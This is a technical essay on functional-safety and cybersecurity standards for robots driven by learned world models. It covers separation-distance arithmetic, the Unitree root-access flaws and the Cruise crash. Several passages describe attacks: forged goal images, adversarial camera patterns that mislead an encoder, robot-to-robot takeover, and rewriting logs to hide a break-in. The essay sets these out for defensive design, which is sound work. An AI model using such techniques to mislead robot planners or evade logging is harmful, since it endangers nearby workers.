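The integrator is responsible for the "robot application", which includes the robot, the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding machines. This term is broader than the 2011 edition's "robot system". The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work next to an arm depends on the whole application, including whether the arm is holding something dangerous, such as a knife.

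Both companies have to assess risks according to ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery. The assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. If a risk is too high, they reduce it first through the design, then through protective measures and finally through instructions. The list of human tasks that the integrator has to consider has grown from 10 to 22 and now includes changes to the application and the integration of software. Installing retrained weights would be such a change.

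A robot's task program is normally a written list of movements, so an integrator can find the point where the gripper passes closest to a worker's hand and reduce the risk there. V-JEPA 2-AC, a learned planner, has no such list. Its movements follow from the weights, the camera image and the goal image, so the integrator has to assume that the arm may move anywhere it physically can. The integrator also has to use the stopping distance for the worst-case pose, whereas with a fixed program the distances for the poses that actually occur are enough.

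### Performance levels and safety functions

The solution is to restrict what the arm can do, whatever the planner outputs. ISO 10218 uses the term "safety functions" for the parts of the control system that do this. One keeps the arm's speed below a limit, and another keeps the arm within a permitted space. "Monitored standstill" checks that a stationary arm stays where it is, and a restart interlock prevents it from moving again until somebody allows it. Part 1 has a binding annex that lists these functions with the event that triggers each one and the intended result.

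A performance level (PL) rates how reliable a safety function is, from PL a, the lowest, to PL e, the highest. ISO 13849-1 defines the levels mainly by the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, which is one that leaves the function unable to protect people. The standard also sets conditions for the circuit's structure and self-tests. Companies may use the safety integrity levels (SIL) of IEC 62061 instead.

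The 2011 edition generally required PL d for all industrial robots. The new one distinguishes two classes.

| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Moving mass up to 10 kg, force up to 50 N and speed up to 250 mm/s | All others |
| Required level | PL b or SIL 1 | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Upper limit for dangerous failures at that PL | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 1,000,000 hours |

A million hours is 114 years of continuous operation. An arm that moves at 0.5 metres per second belongs to Class II regardless of its weight.

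These levels apply to the safety functions. The software that plans the movements does not need one, as long as it cannot override those functions. This resembles ASIL decomposition under ISO 26262. It helps V-JEPA 2-AC, because a network that grasps a box in 5 of 20 attempts could not be shown to meet PL d.

It also means that much of the standard covers things other than the planner. For example, the settings of the safety functions need a checksum, a short number computed from the data that reveals any change. The checksum changes if somebody raises the speed limit, but not if somebody replaces the planner's weights, because the weights are not a safety setting.

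### The cybersecurity clauses

The 2011 edition did not mention cybersecurity. Now both manufacturers and integrators must carry out a threat assessment. Hartmann and colleagues report that if a manufacturer's assessment shows that a threat could lead to a security risk, the manufacturer must protect the communication interfaces, authenticate users and encrypt connections. Integrators must prevent unauthorized access to the controls and tell the user about firewalls and necessary updates. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the clauses apply only as far as cybersecurity affects the robot's safety. They have no equivalent of the graded security levels in IEC 62443.

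For an arm with a world model, the assessment should include the goal image. An attacker who replaces that image can send the arm to a different place without changing any safety function or code. Encryption and passwords help against this, but not against a printed pattern on a cardboard box in front of the camera, because that attack requires no access to the system.

### Three ways to share a workspace

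Until 2025, a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, covered the details of robots working alongside people. Part 2 of ISO 10218 now includes most of that material and describes three methods of collaboration.

Hand-guided control, in which a person leads the arm by hand, is of little use for an arm that is supposed to plan for itself.

With power and force limiting, the arm may touch people but not hurt them. The standard sets force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body and distinguishes two kinds of contact. Contact is transient if the gripper bumps into a forearm that can move away, and quasi-static if it presses a hand against the table. Integrators must measure the forces and pressures with special equipment. Because the planner chooses a new path every time, they would also have to decide which contacts to measure, and would probably end up testing at the highest permitted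 speed in the least favourable places.

The third method is speed and separation monitoring, under which the arm slows down as a person approaches and stops before they can reach it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical installation. A laser scanner watches an inner protective field and an outer warning field. If $d$ is the distance to the nearest person, $d_0$ the edge of the protective field and $d_1$ the edge of the warning field, the arm runs at this fraction of its normal speed between the two edges:

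$$s(d)=\frac{d-d_0}{d_1-d_0}.$$

With the edges at 0.9 and 1.9 metres, a person at 1.4 metres halves the speed. At 0.9 metres the arm stops.

### The separation distance

The size of the protective field follows from a simple idea. By the time the arm has come to rest, the person must not have reached it. The formula adds up everything that shortens the gap in the meantime:

$$S=v_h(T_r+T_s)+v_rT_r+B+C+Z.$$

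Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards them, $T_r$ is the system's reaction time, and $T_s$ is the arm's stopping time after that. $B$ is the distance the arm covers while braking. $C$ allows for how far somebody can reach into the sensor's field before it detects them, and $Z$ allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

Take a person who walks at 1.6 m/s, an arm that moves at 0.5 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds. If the arm brakes evenly, it covers $B = 0.5\times0.3/2 = 0.075$ metres. Without the two allowances,

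$$S=1.6\times0.4+0.5\times0.1+0.075=0.64+0.05+0.075\approx0.77\text{ m}.$$

The allowances can be large. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the ISO 13855 rule for light curtains as $C=8(d-14)$ millimetres, where $d$ is the size of object the curtain can detect. A curtain that detects 30 mm objects adds another 128 mm.

The person's walking accounts for 0.64 of the 0.77 metres, so running the arm at half speed saves only 6 cm if the arm takes just as long to stop. If half the speed also halves the stopping time, the distance falls to 0.44 metres, mainly because the person walks for less time before the arm stops.

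With V-JEPA 2-AC's 16 seconds of planning as the reaction time, the person's term alone would be 26 metres.

### What a prediction of the person's path would save

Most people near a robot are standing at a bench or walking past, not walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, point out that assuming a constant human speed causes needless stops. If a worker spends ten seconds of every half minute inside the protective field, the arm stands idle for a third of the shift. A developer might therefore want to replace the worst-case assumption with a world model's prediction of where the person will go.

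| What the system assumes about the person | Person's share | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| A hand reaches out at 2.0 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.93 m |
| The person walks at 1.6 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.77 m |
| Prediction: the person approaches at 0.5 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.33 m |
| Prediction: the person stands still | 0 | 0.13 m |

ISO 13855 sets the upper two speeds for hands and for walking. The lower rows allow much shorter distances, but a wrong prediction there has serious consequences. If the system keeps a distance of 0.33 metres because it predicts 0.5 m/s, and the person walks in at 1.6 m/s, they reach the arm about 0.16 seconds after the sensor detects them. By then the arm has barely begun to brake and is still moving at 0.4 m/s.

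ISO 10218 treats speed and separation monitoring as a safety function, and whatever sets the separation distance is part of that function. A prediction that shortens the distance must therefore be as reliable as the rest of the function, which for this arm means PL d. A performance level covers failures of the control system, and a wrong prediction from a working computer is a different kind of error. But the person is just as exposed, so it is hard to justify allowing wrong predictions more often than control system failures.

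If somebody approaches the arm 20 times an hour, a limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours allows one dangerous misprediction in 20 million approaches. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the arm meets this limit, the developers would need about 60 million approaches without a dangerous misprediction.

*V-JEPA 2* gives some idea of how well current models predict people's actions. Given a video of somebody cooking, a model using its encoder had to name the person's next action one second in advance. Averaged over the kinds of action, the right answer was among its five best guesses 39.7 per cent of the time, which was 44 per cent better than the previous record. This is far less reliable than one error in 20 million, but the figures are not directly comparable, because choosing among 3,568 possible answers is harder than predicting a position 0.4 seconds ahead.

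A limit on human acceleration would allow a more modest reduction in separation distance that an assessor could check, because a person standing still cannot reach 1.6 m/s instantly. If nobody accelerates by more than 4 m/s², a person starting from rest covers at most 0.32 metres in 0.4 seconds, half the worst-case distance. The integrator would have to justify the 4 m/s² limit and measure the person's speed with equipment that itself meets PL d. Hands would need a separate limit, since they accelerate much faster than bodies.

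Parma and colleagues go in this direction. From the person's measured acceleration, their controller calculates the smallest distance that would occur if the arm now made its slowest possible stop. It then permits only commands that keep this distance large enough. Engineers call such a rule a control barrier function. In its usual form it limits how fast a safety margin $h$ may shrink:

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h.$$

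With a margin of 0.4 metres and $\alpha=2$ per second, for example, the gap may close at no more than 0.8 m/s. This limit falls as the person gets closer, so the arm slows down gradually or moves aside where a simple monitor would have stopped it. The researchers tested two versions, and one strayed 63 per cent less from the planned path than the other, but this result concerns useful work rather than safety. The safety guarantee depends on the measured acceleration, and a person can decide to move differently within 0.4 seconds.

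A learned prediction can be useful without any proof if it stays out of the safety function. The planner could use it to choose movements on the side of the bench where the worker is unlikely to be. The scanner would then stop the arm less often when the prediction is right, and would still stop it when a wrong prediction brings the arm too close to the worker, with some loss of production time. The laser-scanner project uses its data similarly. A camera records where people stand over days of work, and software turns this into a heat map and proposes new boundaries for the scanner's fields, while the scanner still provides the protection.

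### Whether a learned model can be the safety function

ISO 10218 requires a level of reliability but does not specify which technology must achieve it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on functional safety and AI, addresses that question directly. As a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements.

It sorts AI components by how they are used and by how well engineers can assure them. A component may be part of the safety function, help to develop one, or remain outside it and affect it only indirectly, for instance by triggering it more often. V-JEPA 2-AC, used as a planner, belongs in the last group. Class I components can be developed and reviewed under existing safety standards. Class II components can be assured if engineers add other methods to those standards. For Class III components, no sufficient set of methods is known. (These classes are unrelated to the robot classes in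 ISO 10218.) A large world model used as a safety function would presumably fall into Class III today, because nobody can say what its latent state leaves out.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was a committee draft at the time of the European Robotics Forum in 2026. Konstantinova, reporting on the forum for the IET, a British engineering institution, describes a life cycle of fault analysis, mitigation, testing, statistical assessment and monitoring. Possible faults in the draft include gaps in the training data and changes in the surroundings. The draft requires performance figures with explicit confidence levels and introduces an "AI monitor" to detect declining performance during operation. Konstantinova regards such rules as an extension of ISO 10218-1, which assumes predictable behaviour.

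That would fill a gap, and the statistical approach suits learned components better than a list of recommended coding methods. But a confidence level does not reduce the number of tests. If the target is PL d, the developers still need to test the 60 million approaches or give a good argument that fewer are enough. If the monitor is a learned component, it needs assurance too.

Research suggests that safety filters that read latent states are still far from meeting PL d. In the maze experiments by Mootz and colleagues, even the filter with its own encoder accepted 2.1 per cent of dangerous actions. If a planner proposed one dangerous action per hour, the filter would accept about 0.02 per hour, some 20,000 times the limit for PL d. The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers chose a threshold of about 2 per cent and could have set a stricter one. However, the filter already refused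 16 per cent of safe actions, and a stricter threshold would have raised that figure. A stricter threshold also wouldn't catch an error like the one in Seo and colleagues' simulated car, where the world model predicted a harmless outcome.

Unlike a laser scanner, a learned filter can in principle recognize hazards other than closeness, such as a cup about to tip over or a blade pointing the wrong way. It therefore makes sense to put one between the planner and a conventional safety layer. The filter can reject bad actions early, while the conventional layer meets the required performance level without relying on the filter.

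### A small function that engineers can prove

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) gives an example of a proof for a conventional safety layer. The robot is a small four-wheeled vehicle that inspects a nuclear waste store. Ordinary, unverified navigation software drives it. A separate program's only rule is to stop the robot immediately if an obstacle is within 5 cm.

The researchers wrote this program in a language for rule-based decisions and ran a model checker on it, a tool that examines every path the program can take. It confirmed that the program always issues the stop when it registers something too close. Nobody could check a network of 300 million parameters this way. The researchers used a second tool to verify the connection to the navigation software, and then tested the robot in simulation and in a laboratory.

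The proof covers only when to send the stop command, but whether the robot hits a person or wall depends on where it comes to rest. The arm from the separation example needs 12.5 cm to stop, even if the person or obstacle in front of it does not move. With the same reaction and stopping times, 5 cm is enough only at speeds up to 0.2 m/s. The program also relies on the same laser scan as the navigation software it supervises, so neither can detect an obstacle missing from the scan. Benjumea and colleagues state that they verify neither the processing of the sensor data nor the safety of the whole system.

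An integrator can close these gaps with a better sensor, a measured stopping distance and some arithmetic. A conventional layer is crude and stops the arm even for a worker who is only fetching a screwdriver, but its assumptions fit on a single page. For the arm in the example, they are the speeds, the two times, the sensor's accuracy and the scanner's position.

The score V-JEPA 2-AC uses to compare actions does not account for safety stops, so after a stop the planner may well choose the same movement again, which would take another 16 seconds. The developers would have to feed the actions blocked by the safety layer back to the planner. They would also want to log these actions, because repeated attempts to reach into the space where a worker stands are a warning sign even if the scanner catches every one.

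### Robots that fall when they stop

Everything so far relies on a stop being safe. For an arm it nearly always is, and part 1 requires the robot to hold its position if the power fails. A humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. It has to keep its balance while stopping, so its balancing software is part of the stop function.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* reports that the separation distance depends on the stopping time, which varies with the balancing software and where the robot is in its stride. The robot may also be walking towards the boundary that protects people from it, which adds its speed to theirs. If a humanoid walks at 0.5 m/s and needs one second to reach a stable stand, the distance grows from 0.77 to 2.06 metres, with the other values as before.

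The project team used the longest stopping time it had measured and restricted the robot's route and speed. It aimed for components that can reach PL e, the highest performance level, and considered this realistic for the sensors and the safety controller. It claims no certified level for the humanoid as a whole, because nobody has established a failure rate for the chain of software that brings the robot to a standstill. A measured maximum is also a less reliable limit if the balancing software is a learned network, since the next stumble may take longer than any in the tests.

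ISO 10218 is of limited help. Its definition of an industrial robot now includes arms on mobile platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues note that the hazards of moving around remain outside its scope. Akshay Chalana, a reader commenting on The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), takes this to mean that the standard can cover what a humanoid in a factory does with its arms, but not how it walks. That is one reader's interpretation, but it fits the text. A separate ISO project for industrial robots that actively keep their balance, ISO 25785-1, was still under development in 2025.

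## IEC 62443 and the Unitree robot vulnerabilities of 2025

Customers were already using walking robots in 2025, while ISO was still drafting a safety standard for them. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a way to take complete control of four models made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. The magazine knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

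The weakness was in the Bluetooth interface that owners use to connect a robot to Wi-Fi. Every robot had the same built-in encryption key, which Makris had published in July, so having the key did not prove ownership. The software also failed to check what a user sent and could run it with full system rights. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) records that four Unitree models share firmware, so one flaw could affect all of them.

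An intruder within Bluetooth range could therefore run any program on the robot. Makris warned of hidden software that steals data and blocks new firmware. A captured robot could also search for others nearby and infect them. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), which also credits Konstantin Severov with the discovery, describes an attacker walking one robot towards others to take them over. In 2025 the researchers inferred this spread from the access they had gained, and their published demonstration only restarted a robot.

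AHA! estimated the severity at 7.3 out of 10 on the CVSS scale, which covers confidentiality, integrity and availability but not physical injury. It rated the effect on availability as "none", which seems inconsistent with a demonstration that restarts the robot.

### The maker's response and the flaws of 2026

The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. According to AHA!'s timeline, the company replied on 20 July that a fix might take years, and IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree stopped answering that month. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates did not fix the flaw it had described.

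A year later, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he made the attack spread from one robot to another, though he tested this on only two robots in the same room. The Bluetooth attack now required each robot's own key, so Unitree had apparently stopped relying on one shared key for this model. But its cloud service gave out keys without checking who owned the robot, until Unitree fixed this in July 2026. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) reports that nobody had publicly confirmed a fixed firmware version when Laflamme published his findings on 27 August. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists another critical flaw, in the Go2, which was published on 24 October 2026 and has no known exploitation.

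The G1 also has some good security engineering. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) gives it a B+ overall, and one layer of its encryption withstood more than 500 attempts to break it. This did not protect the robot from an intruder who came in through Bluetooth. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) also found that the robot sends data about its sensors and services to outside servers every 300 seconds without telling the operator.

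Other makers' robots may be no safer than Unitree's. Researchers concentrate on Unitree partly because its robots are affordable. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes another platform that has no disclosed vulnerabilities but also no published independent audit.

### Duties of supplier, integrator and operator

IEC 62443 divides responsibility for security among the companies that make, install and use a control system. A company that uses a Unitree robot in a plant has to assign these responsibilities for it, even though the robot is not typical factory equipment.

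Under part 4-1, on secure development, the product supplier sets security requirements, designs and programs the product to meet them, tests it, handles vulnerability reports, delivers updates and tells customers how to use the product securely. A shared key is a design error that a review should find before the product is sold. Leaving researchers without an answer from July to September is a separate failure to handle reports properly.

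The integrator combines products into a working system and has to make sure that they are secure together. For example, it could switch off a robot's Bluetooth interface if it isn't needed, or reject a robot that can't work without it. The operator, which the standard calls the asset owner, runs a security programme under part 2-1. It keeps an inventory, controls access, installs updates and responds to warnings, so it needs someone whose job is to read them. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he had tried to warn the Nottinghamshire police, who were testing a Go2, and that they ignored him.

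The technical requirements fall into seven groups, called foundational requirements. The Unitree findings touch all of them.

| Foundational requirement | What it is for | Weakness or risk in Unitree's robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification and authentication control | Establish who or what is connecting | Every robot accepted the same key |
| 2. Use control | Limit each user to permitted actions | Access to Wi-Fi settings led to full system rights |
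| 3. System integrity | Protect software and data from changes, and check input | The software ran unchecked input |
| 4. Data confidentiality | Keep information from outsiders | The G1 sent data to servers without telling the operator |
| 5. Restricted data flow | Separate parts of the system and control the traffic between them | The set-up interface gave access to the rest of the robot |
| 6. Timely response to events | Record violations and report them in time | Hidden software could work without the owner noticing |
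| 7. Resource availability | Keep the system running under attack | An intruder could restart the robot |

### Security levels 1 to 4

How strictly a system must meet these requirements depends on the attacker it has to withstand.

- SL 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, such as a technician who changes the wrong setting.
- SL 2 protects against deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills.
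- SL 3 protects against sophisticated attacks by people with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control systems.
- SL 4 protects against the same kind of attack with extensive resources and strong motivation.

Engineers set a target security level for each part of the plant, choose products that can meet it, and check the level they have achieved. They can set a different level for each of the seven foundational requirements.

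Attacker skill is an awkward measure because the skill an attack requires can change while the robot stays the same. Finding the Bluetooth flaw took experts, but once they published a working demonstration, someone with general skills could repeat the attack. An operator who bought the robot because only experts could break into it would have had to reconsider on the day of publication.

### A zone plan for a warehouse robot

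A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled connection between zones. Part 3-2 requires engineers to separate safety equipment from other equipment or, if they cannot, to treat the whole zone containing it as safety-related. It recommends separate zones for wireless equipment, temporarily connected equipment such as service laptops, and equipment connected over outside networks.

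Suppose a wheeled robot carries boxes through a warehouse at 1.5 m/s. A small onboard world model predicts the next second, and a large one on a remote server predicts the next half minute of traffic in the aisles. The reference architecture by Feng and colleagues puts training, updates and fleet data in a single cloud layer. A zone plan has to split that layer, because a server that sends predictions should not also be able to replace the robot's software.

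| Zone | Contents | Target level | Permitted traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Laser scanner, safety layer, motor controllers, brakes | SL 3 | Receives planned movements; sends status and blocked actions |
| Planning | Cameras, encoder, planner, working copy of the small model's weights | SL 2 | Receives predicted futures and signed updates; sends latent states, planned movements and log records |
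| Remote prediction | Server, working copy of the large model's weights | SL 2 | Receives latent states and signed updates; sends predicted futures and log records |
| Update | Approved software, master copies of all weights, signing keys | SL 3 | Receives releases that two people have approved; sends signed packages |
| Log | Log store | SL 3 | Receives new records; gives investigators read-only access |
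| Set-up | Bluetooth, Wi-Fi settings, service laptops | SL 2 | Sends network settings to the planning zone while the robot stands still |

The levels are choices for this example. The update zone gets a high level because a forged package would reach every robot in the fleet. The safety zone has no conduit to the update zone, so a technician has to change the safety zone's software at the robot.

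An intruder who takes over the remote server can send false predictions through a properly encrypted conduit, and the planner will accept them. Encryption shows that a message came from the server unaltered, so it does not help when the server itself is compromised. The safety layer still stops the robot in front of a person because it uses its own scanner. However, it would not detect that the robot had parked across a fire exit, so the planner needs its own limits on where the robot may stop.

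Late predictions are a problem even without an intruder. During a network delay of 200 milliseconds, the robot travels 30 centimetres, so the planner has to check the age of each prediction and discard old ones. If no predictions arrive, the robot can continue slowly with the small model or stop.

Liu and colleagues list logs, maps and execution feedback among the things that must stay attributable and trustworthy. The plan therefore has no direct conduit from the log zone to training. Someone must review the logs before they are used for retraining, or one captured robot could influence the next model for the whole fleet.

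The plan would help against the Unitree flaw only if the supplier had built the boundaries into the robot. An integrator can define a boundary between the set-up zone and the planner, but it gives little protection if one program with full system rights handles both. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, advised Unitree owners to use isolated Wi-Fi networks and switch Bluetooth off. That is sensible for a robot that does all its computing on board, but the warehouse robot would lose access to its remote world model.

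### When a security measure delays a stop

Under the separation formula from ISO 10218, an extra reaction time $\Delta t$ increases the required distance by

$$\Delta S=(v_h+v_r)\,\Delta t.$$

If a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot approaching at 1.5 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by about 16 centimetres in the 50 milliseconds needed to encrypt and check a stop command. If the command gets lost and the sender waits a second before repeating it, the gap shrinks by another 3.1 metres. The integrator can include the 50-millisecond delay in the separation distance. The possible one-second delay is a good reason to keep the protective stop entirely on the robot, as the zone plan does.

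Locking an account after several wrong passwords keeps out people who guess, but it can also keep out a supervisor who needs to stop the robot from a control panel, and an attacker can trigger the lockout on purpose. Under IEC 62443, access controls must not prevent "essential functions", which include safety functions, from working. Accounts needed for these functions must not lock, even temporarily, and recording who did what must not significantly delay the system's response.

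A practical rule for the warehouse robot is to let anybody nearby press the emergency stop without logging in, but to require authorization for a restart. A prankster could then halt the work, which is tolerable. The rule is riskier for a humanoid because it may fall when it stops, so an unauthenticated stop command sent by radio could injure somebody. A button on the robot at least requires the person pressing it to be there.

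Checking software for changes also takes time. RoboJEPA's 8 billion parameters occupy about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a complete check at one gigabyte per second takes 16 seconds. The check must not take computing power away from the safety layer. If it finds a change while the robot is moving, the robot needs a safe way to finish or abandon the movement.

### Draft EN 50742

The European draft standard prEN 50742, *Safety of machinery* (CENELEC, 2026), connects these security requirements with machine safety. It deals with "corruption", meaning accidental or illegitimate changes to a machine's data that could create a hazardous situation. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, wrote the draft to support the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Machinery Regulation.

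Designers first carry out the usual risk assessment under ISO 12100, then assess threats to the protective measures. The draft excludes the likelihood of becoming a target, so designers cannot argue that nobody would want to attack the machine. They consider how likely an attack is to succeed, given the attacker's capability, the available time and the machine's exposure. They can then take either of two routes.

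Approach A is for manufacturers who do not use IEC 62443. They give each safety function a safety-related security level, from SRSL 0 for a completely isolated system to SRSL 3 for one connected to the internet. At SRSL 1, the machine checks the integrity of its software at startup, for example with a checksum. SRSL 2 adds periodic checks, and SRSL 3 requires cryptographic checks. An intruder who changes the software can usually compute a matching checksum, but cannot produce a valid cryptographic signature without the secret key.

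Approach B uses selected requirements from IEC 62443 at fixed levels, mostly SL 2, which is meant to protect against attackers with simple means. Under approach A, a robot with a remote world model would probably need SRSL 3. The two scales do not correspond exactly, but CENELEC treats both approaches as equally acceptable, so manufacturers have an obvious incentive to compare the cost of each.

The draft's principle that vulnerabilities "cannot create new hazards" is also doubtful for walking robots. It assumes that the risk assessment has already found every hazard and that an attack can only disable the protection. That works for a press, whose tool moves along one path. A risk assessment for a walking robot may cover collisions but is unlikely to include the robot following somebody through a building, because no accidental fault would make it do that.

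The draft has two exclusions that matter for world models. It does not cover external services, so it applies to the robot's interface with the remote server but not to the server itself. It also leaves out the user's role, which IEC 62443 covers in detail. At SRSL 3, the robot has to check that input is correctly formed and makes sense in context. This is feasible for a speed command, but nobody has a comparable rule for a camera image, in which a pattern designed to mislead the encoder is still a valid set of pixels.

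Comments on the draft closed at the European level on 27 February 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, which the consultancy last amended on 5 October 2026, national standards bodies were then voting on the final draft. The wording may therefore differ from the version discussed here. After CENELEC publishes the standard, the European Commission must cite it before compliance gives manufacturers a legal presumption of conformity. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026) reports that the Commission intends to cite standards with restrictions where they leave gaps in new requirements, including cybersecurity.

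### Protecting the log

An intruder with full system rights can erase the evidence of the break-in. IEC 62443-3-3 has several requirements that address this.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Auditable events | Record access, request errors, system events, backups and restores, configuration changes, signs of reconnaissance and events affecting the log. Each record has a timestamp, source, category, type, event number and result |
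| Storage capacity | Provide enough space and reduce the chance of running out; higher levels add a warning before the store is full |
| Recording failures | Alert staff and keep essential functions running |
| Timestamps | Provide the time for each record; higher levels add synchronized clocks, and SL 4 protects the time source |
| Protection | Prevent unauthorized reading, changes and deletion; SL 4 adds media that can be written only once |

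Under approach A, the EN 50742 draft requires manufacturers to protect logs from tampering and keep records of interventions for at least five years. Approach B sets the same minimum period and adopts the IEC requirements on events and storage, but not the separate requirement to protect audit records. This may be an oversight, since records are of little use if anyone could have edited them.

One common way to make changes visible is a hash chain. A hash function $H$ turns data of any length into a short value that changes if the data change. For each new record $r_i$, the robot computes

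$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\Vert\,r_i),$$

where $\Vert$ means that the previous value and the new record are joined together. Changing an old record changes every later value. An intruder who controls the robot can simply recompute the whole chain, so the robot has to send the latest value to the separate log zone at short intervals. If it does so every ten seconds, the intruder can rewrite at most the last ten seconds before the takeover without being found out. Missing values reveal that recording has stopped, though a network failure looks the same.

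A chain does not verify that records are true, so after the takeover the intruder can falsely record that the safety layer blocked nothing, and the log zone will preserve the entry unchanged. Records that come directly from the safety zone, with its own key, provide an independent comparison.

Security records also need to be stored separately from the planner's latent states. A single latent state of V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 0.7 megabytes at two bytes per number, as much as several thousand short security records. If both go into one store that overwrites its oldest entries when full, ordinary driving could erase the evidence of a break-in within hours. An intruder could speed this up by making the planner produce more predictions.

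IEC 62443 and the EN 50742 draft do not specify what a world model should log. A configuration record might show that somebody installed new weights, but no listed event covers the model's predictions or the assumptions behind them. The draft's list of interventions is narrower because it covers safety-related software and settings, so new weights for a planner outside the safety function would not need an entry. The draft also excludes actions that trigger a safe state, such as interrupting a light curtain, and does not require the tracing log to keep software binaries. A manufacturer could therefore meet the draft's logging rules and still be unable to rerun the planner or count how often the safety layer had stopped it.

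## Updates and rollbacks in the Cruise and Waymo recalls

Unitree's customers had to wait for the manufacturer to fix the vulnerability in their robots. Cruise and Waymo, two American robotaxi companies, owned their fleets and could change the software in every car. Both did so after their cars misjudged a situation on the road. A rollback, or return to an earlier software version, was at least conceivable for Waymo because an update had introduced its fault, whereas Cruise's fault had been in its driverless software for two years.

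### The crash of 2 October 2023

A driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian crossing against the signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her at 35 km/h and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, reconstructed the events from the car's data. Its heavily redacted analysis is in a file that Cruise (2024) submitted to California's utilities regulator.

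The car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, almost two seconds before they collided, the car's predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked those paths only against the car's own route and did not consider what would happen if the woman and the Nissan collided.

Exponent doubts that the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but it calculates that the last moment for braking was 0.78 seconds before impact, when she had just landed in the lane. Koopman concludes that the car had enough time. It would have had to react instantly to her landing, so his argument is stronger if the car is expected to respond to an earlier warning. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so a system that treated a collision in the next lane as a danger would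 have had about two seconds to react before it had to brake.

The car sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, struck her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About 0.05 seconds later it started moving again.

Cruise's software based its response to a collision on the kind of object, the place of impact and the likely severity. In this case a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact led to the milder response of pulling over to the outermost lane. The lidar detected little of the person lying right in front of the bumper except a raised leg that pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and inferred a side impact.

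The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so it drove on to find another place to stop, dragging the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It would apparently have stayed where it was if either the inference or the map had been right.

### A side impact as an unchecked assumption

Pulling over was acceptable only if the assumption that the person was beside the car was correct. Several other signals in the car conflicted with that assumption or at least cast doubt on it.

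| Time from impact | Signal | What the car did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | Something occupies the road directly ahead | Braked and steered slightly to the right |
| 0.23 s | The anti-lock brakes react as the left front wheel runs over her | Continued braking |
| 0 to 8.8 s | The left camera shows her feet and lower legs | Detected the legs briefly but did not track them |
| 3.8 s | A wheel spins because her body resists the car's movement | Activated traction control |
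| 5.8 s | The wheels' rotations no longer match | Declared a degraded state and stopped by 8.8 s |

The first two signals were available before the car moved off. A log entry listing the assumption, the single object track behind it and the signals against it would have shown crash reviewers that the assumption was weak. A human could not have used the entry during the crash, because a twentieth of a second is too short to read it. The software would have needed a rule that compares the signals and keeps the car still if they disagree.

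Koopman goes further and argues that a car that has probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her should not move without a remote operator's permission. This would leave more cars stopped in traffic, and San Francisco already had complaints about Cruise cars obstructing emergency crews. After contact with a person, though, it is still better for a car to wait unnecessarily than to move when it shouldn't.

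Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The crash therefore falls under ISO 21448, like the Uber crash in Tempe.

### What Cruise told the regulators

The car's full video was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until it had processed the rest of the data at 6:28. By then an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had dragged the woman. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose review Cruise commissioned, more than 100 employees knew this before the company briefed officials that day.

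One of those briefings was with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. A Cruise employee played the video over a poor connection and waited for questions. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but NHTSA recorded in a later consent order that Cruise's written one-day report left out what the car did after its first stop. The ten-day report also left this out.

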